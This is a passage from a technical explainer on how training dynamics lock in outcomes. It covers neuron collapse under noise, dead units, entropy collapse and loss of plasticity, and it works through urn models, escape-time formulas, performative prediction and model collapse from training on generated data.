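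Let θ be that distance, and suppose that the loss pushes it up at a rate of 0.02 while noise gives it a volatility of 0.3. θ then follows geometric Brownian motion. A rough step-by-step version multiplies θ by either 1.32 or 0.72 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.02, so the average distance grows by 2% a step. But a typical path has about as many rises as falls, and each pair of one rise and one fall multiplies θ by 1.32 × 0.72, or about 0.95, so the typical distance shrinks by about 2.5% a step.

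The continuous version gives the same result. The logarithm of θ drifts at the growth rate minus half the square of the volatility, which is 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025. After 100 units of time, the average distance is 7.4 times its starting value, but the median is 0.08 times. About one path in five is above its starting value. After 1,000 units, fewer than one in 200 is, but the values on those few paths are large enough to keep the average growing. A training run is a single path, so the person running it should expect something like the median.

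For one dimension, Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts training if

L''(0) + D''(0)/2 > 0

and does not if the sum is negative. L''(0) is the curvature of the loss at the set. It is negative if the loss pushes weights away. D measures the strength of the noise, and D''(0) is larger the faster the noise grows with distance. In the example L''(0) is −0.02 and D''(0) is 0.09, so the sum is 0.025 and the set attracts. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Cutting the learning rate to less than four ninths of its value would therefore make the same set repel.

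In the double well with h = 0, for example, the ridge at w = 0 is the highest point between the two valleys and has curvature −1. If the noise is proportional to w and its volatility exceeds √2, the weight settles on the ridge. Noise of constant size would not have this effect, because it would keep moving the weight even at w = 0.

These results concern a continuous approximation of training, and in many dimensions Chen and colleagues give only a sufficient condition. They still found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights in trained image classifiers. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had less regular effects, which the ratio of learning rate to batch size does not explain.

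Such a collapse can be useful. At a high learning rate, the classifiers' training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. Training them longer at that rate before lowering it still improved their final accuracy, and the networks had fewer independent neurons by the time the rate was lowered. Chen and colleagues suggest that the collapse removed capacity that would otherwise have fitted noise in the data. Without that capacity, the network could struggle if it later has to learn something harder.

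Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, ask how networks reach states that further training cannot leave. They treat two units as linked while their weights are close together. Their theory predicts that units merge in whole blocks when a network consists of nested copies of the same parts. The variance between runs peaks briefly during a block merge, because some runs have merged and others have not. In a toy comparison with 32 units, a network arranged as a branching tree ended as a single cluster in 47% of runs, while a flat layer of the same units got down to two clusters but never one.

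They also showed that these traps can be fragile. When they changed the task in a toy model, merged units separated again, because the units were very close but not exactly equal and the new task turned an attracting set into a repelling one. Lee and colleagues showed that small training steps are invertible, which implies that in exact arithmetic, training approaches an invariant set without ever reaching it. Rounding can remove the last difference and make the units exactly equal.

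Most large models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Under Adam, two neurons stay identical only if both their weights and these averages match. Ramachandran and Sra derived a sufficient condition for trapping under Adam and tested it on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The condition held at 50 to 62% of checkpoints, so the pull toward trapping in that model is intermittent. Nobody has yet repeated the measurement at large scale.

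### Dead units

A unit can also stop learning with weights far from zero. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs max(0, wx + b) with w = 1 and b = −3, and every input x lies between 0 and 2, then wx + b is always negative and the unit always outputs zero. Researchers call such a unit dead. Its w and b receive no gradient because the sum is negative, and its outgoing weights receive none because they multiply an output of zero.

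Whether the unit stays dead depends on its inputs. An input of 4 would make it output 1 and start learning again. In a deeper layer, the inputs come from earlier layers, which continue to train and may revive it. In the first layer, only new data can revive it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, doesn't, because if w and b shrink in proportion, wx + b stays negative for the same inputs.

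Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured how many units die during long training. They trained a network on 800 versions of the handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and counted a unit as dead if it output zero for all of 2,000 random images. With ordinary gradient descent, up to 25% of units had died by the end. With Adam, the share rose early and levelled off at around 60%. LeakyReLU units, which Mutlu used as a control, avoid this particular problem.

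### Committing to an option too early

In reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions, receives rewards and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the available actions. The policy also determines what the learner finds out, because the learner gets no further evidence about an action it stops choosing.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that chooses between two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. It picks the better option with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Before each update it subtracts a baseline b from the reward, so a reward above b makes the chosen option more likely and a reward below b makes it less likely. Under natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly it affects the probabilities, picking the better option adds α(1 − b)/p to θ, where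 α is the step size. Picking the worse one adds αb/(1 − p).

With b = −1, even a reward of 0 counts as good, so whichever option the learner picks becomes more likely. The table shows what happens if the learner starts at θ = 0 with step size α = 0.5 and is unlucky.

| Times in a row it has picked the worse option | θ | Probability of picking the better option next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
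| 1 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 2 | −1.68 | 16% |
| 3 | −2.28 | 9% |
| 4 | −2.83 | 6% |

The probability that the learner never picks the better option is 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 and so on, which comes to about 0.24. Yet for any p, the two possible changes to θ average out to +α, toward the better option. At p = 6%, picking the better option once would raise θ by about 18, but most learners in that position won't pick it soon, and p keeps falling until they do. The average θ therefore moves toward the better option while many individual learners move away from it, as in geometric Brownian motion.

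Chung and colleagues ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with the baseline b set to −1. As the step size increased, the proportion that settled on the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because both possible updates then raise θ.

People usually choose baselines to reduce the variance of updates, but lower variance does not always stop a learner from committing too early. With three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises variance can still trap the learner on the 0.7 option. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance but leads to the best option with certainty. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient also reaches the best policy with the most common baseline, an estimate of the average reward under the current policy.

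Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that without a baseline, and with positive rewards, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of committing to any of the available options. They explain this using the committal rate, which is how fast a learner that keeps picking the same option becomes less likely to try another. If the probability of trying another option falls like 1/t after t steps, these probabilities add up to infinity, and the learner will eventually try one. If it falls like 1/t², their sum is finite and the learner may never do so.

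This produces a trade-off between speed and certainty. Mei and colleagues show that, when rewards have no noise, a method with no outside information about which option is best can be certain of finding it only if it converges no faster than order 1/t. Plain policy gradient, which lacks the rescaling, converges to the best option in their setting, but Chung and colleagues found that with a negative baseline it could still spend a long time near a bad policy.

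None of these policies is strictly absorbing, since p never reaches zero, but the learner is locked in because it may never make the choice that would release it. Forcing it to try every option with at least some small fixed probability, and correcting the updates for the forced choices, prevents this lock-in for any bounded baseline.

### Loss of variety in language models

A language model faces a similar choice at every token (a word or piece of a word), but with many thousands of options. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model generates solutions, a program marks them, and training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely. Researchers track the variety in the model's choices with entropy, which for one token is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when the options are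 equally likely. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages entropy over the tokens in a model's answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. If the agent were choosing between two tokens and entropy were measured with natural logarithms, the probability of the less likely token would have fallen from about 5% to a little over 1%. Much as in the two-option example, rewarded answers become more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives, and alternatives it never tries cannot earn a reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same pattern, with entropy falling sharply early in training and staying low unless the developers intervene.

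Some of this fall in entropy is a normal part of learning. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when H reaches zero. If the formula applied to the search agent, the drop in entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the improvement still available. A model whose entropy fell as it learned mediocre solutions would then have little room left to find better ones.

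Entropy collapse brings problems beyond lost exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with lower entropy give less varied answers, and that more severe collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely.

Researchers disagree about what causes entropy collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on network architecture, training dynamics and the limits that training algorithms place on each update. It also proposes that accumulated variance gradually degrades the distribution that training aims for. The most informative evidence comes from *UloRL* (2025), which changes the update to skip tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. In all three models tested, entropy fell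 under the ordinary update and rose under the modified one, so rewarding correct answers does not inevitably cause the collapse.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a fixed reward for entropy is not enough to prevent collapse. *Scaling Up RL* had some success with a bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy near a target, but this adds another sensitive setting to tune. Entropy can also rise so high that randomness overwhelms the learning signal, which *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls entropy explosion. It also reports that rigid templates replaced varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" during such training, so high entropy does not guarantee varied reasoning.

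### Loss of plasticity

Parts of a network can stop learning when units die or neurons merge. Loss of plasticity is the broader effect, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it forgets old skills.

Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes to make thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses, and trained one network on these tasks in turn. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the network went through the training images 250 times. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy on new tasks meant that the network was learning less well.

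On early tasks the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened at every step size tried. The researchers reset the output weights before each new task, so the damage must have been in the hidden layers.

A second experiment compared continued training with training from scratch. A network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier data still available. For the first few additions it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. This is the loss of accuracy from warm-starting that Ash and Adams found, repeated over many rounds.

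The problem can arise even when the task never changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use on language models. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. The ground stayed the same, but the data the robot learned from kept changing with its behaviour.

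As networks lost plasticity, more of their units died, their weights grew and their units became more redundant. Each of these changes could slow learning, but they don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse without changing any of the three measures much. In a separate test, learning deteriorated with all six activation functions, including LeakyReLU.

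### Do large language models lose plasticity?

These networks were small and their tasks changed abruptly, so they are weak evidence of how soon a language model would have the same problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting token embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After every full cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, and then discarded it. They also reset the optimizer at the start of each language, so running averages left over from the previous language cannot explain the results.

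At first, training on other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later the trend reversed in every model, and it did so later in larger ones. The fitted relationship is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the reversal. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the reversal by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters the formula predicts a reversal after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion about 9 trillion.

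These predictions extend far beyond the largest model tested, and some of the smaller models fit the curve poorly. Springer and colleagues provided some outside support in 2025, when they found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, though seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. But T marks the point at which the model learns Vietnamese best, just before it starts getting worse, so a model past T may still learn faster than it did after its first cycle. The effects were also small. At its best, the 314-million-parameter model's score had improved by only a little over 1.5%. At least over the lengths of training studied, the effects were much milder than the collapse Dohare and colleagues saw.

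Three of the smaller models eventually lost plasticity even when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model, which lost plasticity more severely, showed no build-up of inactive units after its fifth cycle.

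### Reopening a closed route

Dohare and colleagues restored the ability to learn by replacing units while training continued. Their method, continual backpropagation, scores each hidden unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. At intervals, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

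The new unit has no immediate effect on the output, but its random incoming weights make it respond to inputs. Gradient descent can therefore change its outgoing weights, unlike those of a neuron whose weights are all zero, which stays stuck. The method cannot replace a new unit until a protection period has passed. In the experiment with 100 classes, replacing about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

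Simpler methods worked in some cases. Penalising large weights kept the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, but only slowed the decline on scrambled digits, where units continued to die. Combining the penalty with small random changes to the weights almost eliminated that decline, although too much noise made it worse. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random element that gradient descent lacks, but the penalty alone worked on ImageNet, which suggests that some tasks do not require one.

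Whether a network can leave a state with identical neurons or a neuron at zero depends on the update rule. Noise added directly to the weights separates identical neurons and moves a neuron away from zero, while weight decay does neither. Dropout can separate identical neurons by switching off one and not the other, but it does not move a neuron away from zero.

A network that escapes such a state does not recover what it had learned before. Suppose two neurons with weights of 3 and 1 merge at 2. Noise can separate them, but nothing in the merged pair indicates whether they started at 3 and 1 or at 5 and −1. Replacing a unit provides fresh capacity, but the network must relearn from data whatever the old unit did. Continual backpropagation selects units for replacement based on recent use, so a unit that mattered only for an earlier task may be among the first replaced.

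## How chance and feedback fix one outcome among several

In many systems, feedback amplifies early chance events. For example, an unlucky start can lock a reinforcement learner into the worse of two options. The simplest of these systems can be solved exactly, and the solutions show when an early chance event determines the outcome and how long its effect lasts.

### Urns and increasing returns

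The Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles towards a limit that differs from run to run. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black balls, the probability density of the limit *x* is proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1) (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). With one ball of each colour this density is flat, so every final share is equally likely.

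The probability of drawing ten reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11. The urn then holds eleven red balls and one black, and the long-run share of red, x, has density 11x¹⁰. Red ends up in the majority with probability 1 − (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.9995. Its exact share is less certain and ends below 76% in one run in twenty.

Nothing in the rule favours red. The expected share of red after the next draw always equals its present share, but each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills, and the share approaches a random limit. Pemantle notes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this limit, and that economists call it "lock-in".

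The order of the colours does not affect the probability of a sequence. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The draws therefore have the same statistics as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss. This means we cannot tell from one run whether early accidents fixed the outcome or something had fixed it in advance. Telling these apart requires repeated runs from the same start, which is why experiments on path dependence train the same network with many seeds.

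Friedman's urn changes the rule so that each draw also adds some balls of the colour not drawn. The share of red then always converges to one half instead of a random limit. This holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But the expected distance from one half then shrinks like n^(−2/1001) after n draws, so halving it takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws, and the urn is locked in on any practical timescale.

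A more general urn model adds a red ball with probability f(x), where x is the current share of red balls and f can be almost any function. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) lists three independent discoveries of this model, one of them in 1983 by Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, who returned to it in *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (1987). Economists use the model for markets with increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people own it.

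Suppose each new customer asks three earlier customers, chosen at random, and buys whichever of two products most of them own. If a share x of earlier customers own the red product, the next customer buys red with probability f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. At a share of 60%, that probability is 64.8%, so the leader tends to extend its lead. In markets where customers sample this way, one company almost surely reaches a monopoly in the limit, according to *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022).

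That paper also considers customers who sometimes buy the opposite of what most people in their sample chose. If customers who ask three people follow the majority 90% of the time, the market still locks in, but with a share of about 85% for one product and 15% for the other. If they follow it only 80% of the time, the market always returns to an even split. The threshold is five sixths. A small lead grows above this threshold because the slope of f at the even split is greater than 1, and fades below it because the slope is less than 1.

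### Lock-in when the steps shrink

Urns and many learning algorithms are cases of stochastic approximation, in which

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)[h(x(n)) + noise].

Here h is the average direction of the update, a(n) is the step size at step n, and the noise averages to zero. In stochastic gradient descent, h is minus the gradient of the loss. In the Pólya urn, h is zero, and a(n) is one divided by the number of balls after the draw.

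The lock-in probability of an attractor is the chance that a learner in its basin at step n₀ converges to it. Kamal (2010), in *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation*, bounds this probability using b(n₀), the sum of the squares of all step sizes from n₀ onwards. The theory assumes that the step sizes add up to infinity, so that the learner can travel any distance, and that their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions.

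An older theorem that Kamal cites gives a lock-in probability of 1 − O(b(n₀)), which means that the chance of ending up elsewhere is at most some constant times b(n₀). Kamal improves this to

1 − O(exp(−c/b(n₀)^(1/4)))

for a positive constant c, if very large noise values are exponentially rare. Yaji and Bhatnagar (2018), in *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps*, assume a firm limit on the noise relative to the size of the state. In d dimensions the chance of failure is then at most 2d·exp(−K/b(n₀)), where K is another constant. Their result also covers update rules that jump abruptly from one place to another.

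With steps of 1/n, b(n₀) is about 1/n₀, so the older bound on failure falls by a factor of 100 between step 100 and step 10,000. Over the same interval, the multiplier of c in Kamal's bound rises from about 3 to 10, and the multiplier of K in Yaji and Bhatnagar's rises from 100 to 10,000. The constants depend on the basin and the noise, and all three bounds hold only once n₀ is large enough. The bounds show how quickly lock-in becomes more certain, but a developer could not use them to get an actual probability.

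The bounds depend on squared steps because variances add. If the noise has variance 1, all the noise still to come has a combined variance of at most b(n₀). If the edge of the basin is 0.5 away, then by a standard inequality for such sums, the chance that the accumulated noise ever reaches 0.5 is at most b(n₀)/0.25, or about 4% from step 100 and 0.04% from step 10,000. A learner that stays in the basin therefore becomes less likely to leave over time, because the remaining noise has a smaller combined variance.

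Constant steps remove this protection. The sum of their squares is infinite, and each stretch of training adds as much noise as the one before. In the double well with h = 0, unbounded noise will eventually push w over the ridge. But if the error in the gradient never exceeds 0.385, it acts like an h that varies within the range where the left valley survives, and with small steps w stays in that valley for good.

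Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, then raise it for fine-tuning. This makes b(n₀) large again, so a model that was locked in at the end of one run may not stay locked in during the next.

### How long escape takes when noise is constant

If the noise has constant strength, a learner can leave its valley, but it may need a very long time. For a single weight, the standard approximation for the average time, which goes back to the physicist Hendrik Kramers, is

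T ≈ 2π / √(L''(v)·|L''(r)|) × exp(ΔL/D).

L''(v) and L''(r) are the curvatures of the loss at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the ridge, and ΔL is the height of the ridge above the valley. D is the noise level, defined so that where the loss is flat, the weight's variance would grow by 2D per unit of time. One unit of time is 1/α steps of size α.

In the double well with h = 0, the curvature is 2 in the valleys and −1 at the ridge, which is 0.25 above the valleys. The first factor is therefore 2π/√2, or about 4.44. At D = 0.05 the exponential factor is e⁵, and the average wait is about 660 time units. At D = 0.025 the factor is e¹⁰, and the wait is about 98,000.

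These waits vary widely between runs, because the chance of escape in the next moment barely depends on how long the weight has already been in the valley. After 1,000 time units, about 78% of the higher-noise runs have crossed the ridge, but only 1% of the lower-noise runs have. Someone who watched a few lower-noise runs for that long would probably conclude that the weight would never leave the valley.

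If the gradient noise has variance σ² at each step, D equals ασ²/2, where α is the step size. With σ = 1, a step size of 0.1 gives D = 0.05 and an average wait of 6,600 steps. Halving the step size halves D and doubles the number of steps per unit of time to 20, so the average wait grows to almost 2 million steps. Halving the step size can therefore make a temporary state outlast the training run.

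A small pull from the data has an equally large effect. Setting h to 0.2 keeps both valleys but makes the left one shallower, with a ridge only 0.08 above it. At D = 0.025, a weight in the left valley crosses after roughly 150 time units instead of 98,000. Returning takes about 900 million time units because the weight must climb 0.48.

Applying the formula to a real network would require knowing the height of the lowest ridge across all the routes out, and nobody can search millions of dimensions to find it. Gradient noise also varies in strength from place to place. This matters because noise that vanishes at a state, as it does at Chen and colleagues' collapsed states, cannot drive a network out of it. The exponential dependence on ridge height and noise probably carries over to networks, but specific waiting times probably do not.

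### Models that change what they predict

In the double well, the pull of the data comes from outside the learner, but a model in use can change the data its developers later train on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky. The high rate makes them more likely to default, and a default then appears to confirm the prediction.

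Let θ be the model's parameters and P(θ) the distribution of data that results from using that model. In repeated retraining, the developers collect data from P(θ), fit the best model to those data, deploy it and start again. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Such a model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

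ε < γ/β.

Changing the model's parameters θ by a distance s shifts the data distribution P(θ) by at most εs, where ε is the sensitivity and the shift is measured by how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the gradient changes with either the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, any two starting models therefore converge to the same model, and feedback alone causes no lock-in.

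Suppose a forecaster predicts the share θ of people who will buy the red product, publishes the forecast and retrains on the result with squared error. For this loss γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. If buyers respond to a forecast as the customers in the urn market responded to a market share, a share of 3θ² − 2θ³ buy red. A first forecast of 60% leads to sales of 64.8%, which becomes the next forecast, and later forecasts rise to 71.6%, 80.3% and eventually 100%. If the first forecast is 40%, the forecasts eventually fall to zero.

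Here ε, the steepest slope of the buyers' response, is 1.5. If 20% of buyers do the opposite of what the forecast suggests, ε falls to 0.9 and every forecast ends at 50%. In both the urn market and retraining, only one outcome is possible if a change in the share or the forecast always changes the response by a smaller amount.

When the condition fails, retraining can cycle instead of locking in. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. In another, the loss is linear, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however small ε is.

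"Performative Prediction" also shows by example that a stable model may not be the best one. The paper leaves the distribution of a feature X open, but in the simplest case X is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The model predicts an event with probability 1/2 + θX, and the event occurs with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ converges to μ/(1 − ε), but the average squared error is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε).

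If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25. For X = 1, the model then predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. At the optimum, θ is 0.33, and the model predicts 83% for an event that happens 77% of the time. The optimal model has a lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because its predictions push people towards more predictable outcomes, but it is overconfident, so a developer might prefer the stable model.

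The gap can be much larger. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, but this bound may be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest possible error on the data it causes. In its example, this happens once ε exceeds γ/(2β), well inside the range where retraining reliably converges, so reliable convergence is not evidence that a feedback loop is harmless.

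A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) analyzes the network's predictions instead. It proves that they converge to a unique stable set under a similar condition on sensitivity. If the set of functions the network can represent is not convex, the result guarantees only that the predictions end up near a stable set, at a distance that depends on the network's approximation error.

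Including older data in retraining can help it converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves convergence for retraining on data from the last two deployments, with a sensitivity limit a third higher than for retraining on the latest data alone. In this analysis, using two deployments gives the strongest guarantee, and using more than five gives a weaker one than using only the latest.

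Work in 2026 has extended these guarantees without removing their main limits. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves that retraining against the worst distribution near the observed one converges to a neighbourhood of the stable point. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates that ordinary retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions on convexity, smoothness and sensitivity fails. For most deployed systems nobody has measured ε, so whether they meet the sensitivity condition is unknown.

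### Training on generated data

A generative model's output can enter its successors' training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting loss of quality "model collapse". Models first lose the rare parts of the original distribution, then converge on a narrow distribution that may look little like the original.

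In the simplest case, each generation copies the frequencies in its training data exactly and then generates M new examples to train the next. An item with frequency 1/M fails to appear among M examples with probability (1 − 1/M)^M, which is about 37% for large M. Once it is missing, no later generation can produce it. The only states the process cannot leave are those in which every example is the same, so with probability 1 it ends in one of them. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

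Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the variance shrinks toward zero when each generation fits a normal distribution to M examples from the previous one. The estimate of the variance is unbiased, so the average variance over many runs stays constant, but as with geometric Brownian motion, a few runs with unusually high variance keep that average up. The typical variance shrinks because the random factor that multiplies it at each generation has an average logarithm of about −1/(M − 1). With M = 100, the median variance after 1,000 generations is about 1/25,000 of the original.

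They then tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. They measured perplexity on real text, where a lower value means better prediction. Fine-tuning on real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations still learned part of the task from generated text, but did worse than the model trained on real articles. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

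The experiment covers only a few generations, whereas the theorems concern the limit of infinitely many. It also used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the generated text was probably narrower than the model's own distribution from the start. This would speed up the loss of rare material.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers do not normally throw away old data. They trained sequences of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. Loss on test stories rose when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data.

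Accumulating data also enlarges the training set, so a control used entirely synthetic data that grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly. The theory for linear models gives the same pattern, with test error growing in proportion to the number of generations if data are replaced, growing with the logarithm of that number in the control, and staying below a fixed limit if data accumulate.

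An urn model illustrates why. The urn starts with 100 balls, half red and half black. Each generation consists of new balls, each copying the colour of a ball drawn with replacement from the previous generation. Variety is the probability that two random balls differ in colour. The table gives the average variety that remains, relative to the start.

| Generations | New balls replace old ones, 100 each time | New balls replace old ones, 100 more each time | 100 new balls join all the old ones |
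|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 96% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 94% | 99.4% |

When the new balls join the old, each batch makes up a smaller fraction of the total (1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on), so the share of red moves in smaller steps. The squares of these fractions have a finite sum, as in the Pólya urn, so the random changes shrink fast enough for variety to survive, even though the original balls become a vanishing fraction of the total.

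Accumulation also makes early errors permanent. In the example, the final share of red typically differs from the original by about 4 percentage points, with no fresh real data to pull it back. If new balls instead replace old ones and 10% of each batch comes from the original half-and-half mixture, the share of red varies more, by about 11 percentage points, and never settles, but a colour that disappears can return.

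Accumulation worked better in some of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests than in others. It kept test loss roughly constant for a model that generates molecular structures. For a model that generates faces, error still rose, though more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared. The children's stories used as "real" data in the language experiments were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

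*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some papers find accumulating data keeps error bounded, while others argue that it only delays collapse or that mixing real and synthetic data is not enough. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error keeps growing, which excludes a model that stabilises at a lower quality. Someone who wants each model to be as good as one trained on real data would count that model as collapsed too.

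Another option is to generate much more data each time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how large the training sets must be to prevent collapse. In the urn with replacement, some variety survives on average if the sum of 1/M over all generations is finite, where M is the batch size. Batches that double each time meet this condition, but batches of 100, 200, 300 and so on do not, although they lose variety slowly.

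By 2026, researchers commonly distinguished between replacing earlier training data with model output and adding the output to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of variance as inevitable when data is replaced, whatever the model's capacity, and cites work showing that training is stable in the long run when data accumulates. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* suggests that even successive learners trained on each other's output need not degenerate and can instead settle on a structured dataset. According to the paper, the theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks and more realistic data.

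### Feedback between language models and their users

Language models and people also learn from each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. Their mathematical model has one language model and N − 1 people, all estimating the same number. Each receives a new noisy measurement at every step. The people report their beliefs only to the language model, which combines the reports and sends the result back.

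The language model weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the model's by λ₂. The model's answer already includes each person's earlier report, but nobody corrects for this, so they count the same evidence again on every round trip. Qiu and colleagues prove that the shared belief converges to the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and almost surely converges to some other value if it is greater than 1.

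With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. The weight of old evidence grows by about 10% per step, while the weight of each new measurement stays the same. About half the weight in the final belief comes from the first seven rounds. As in the Pólya urn, the early draws largely determine the outcome, but here confidence also grows exponentially.

Under this theorem, the final belief can still be close to the truth. In this example, the language model's own measurements count ten times as much as any one person's, and later rounds count less and less. Even so, the final belief is about as accurate as a plain average of 1,300 measurements, so its typical error is about 3% of a single measurement's. A large error is more likely if the early evidence is biased or the truth later changes, because new evidence eventually has almost no influence.

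The threshold also depends on how trust changes with group size. Qiu and colleagues call it a fairly weak condition, since with 100 people, weights just over 0.1 meet it. But they note that people trust each member less as a group grows. If the language model averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1), and a larger population no longer makes lock-in more likely. Fact-checking and knowledge the model gets from elsewhere would also work against lock-in.

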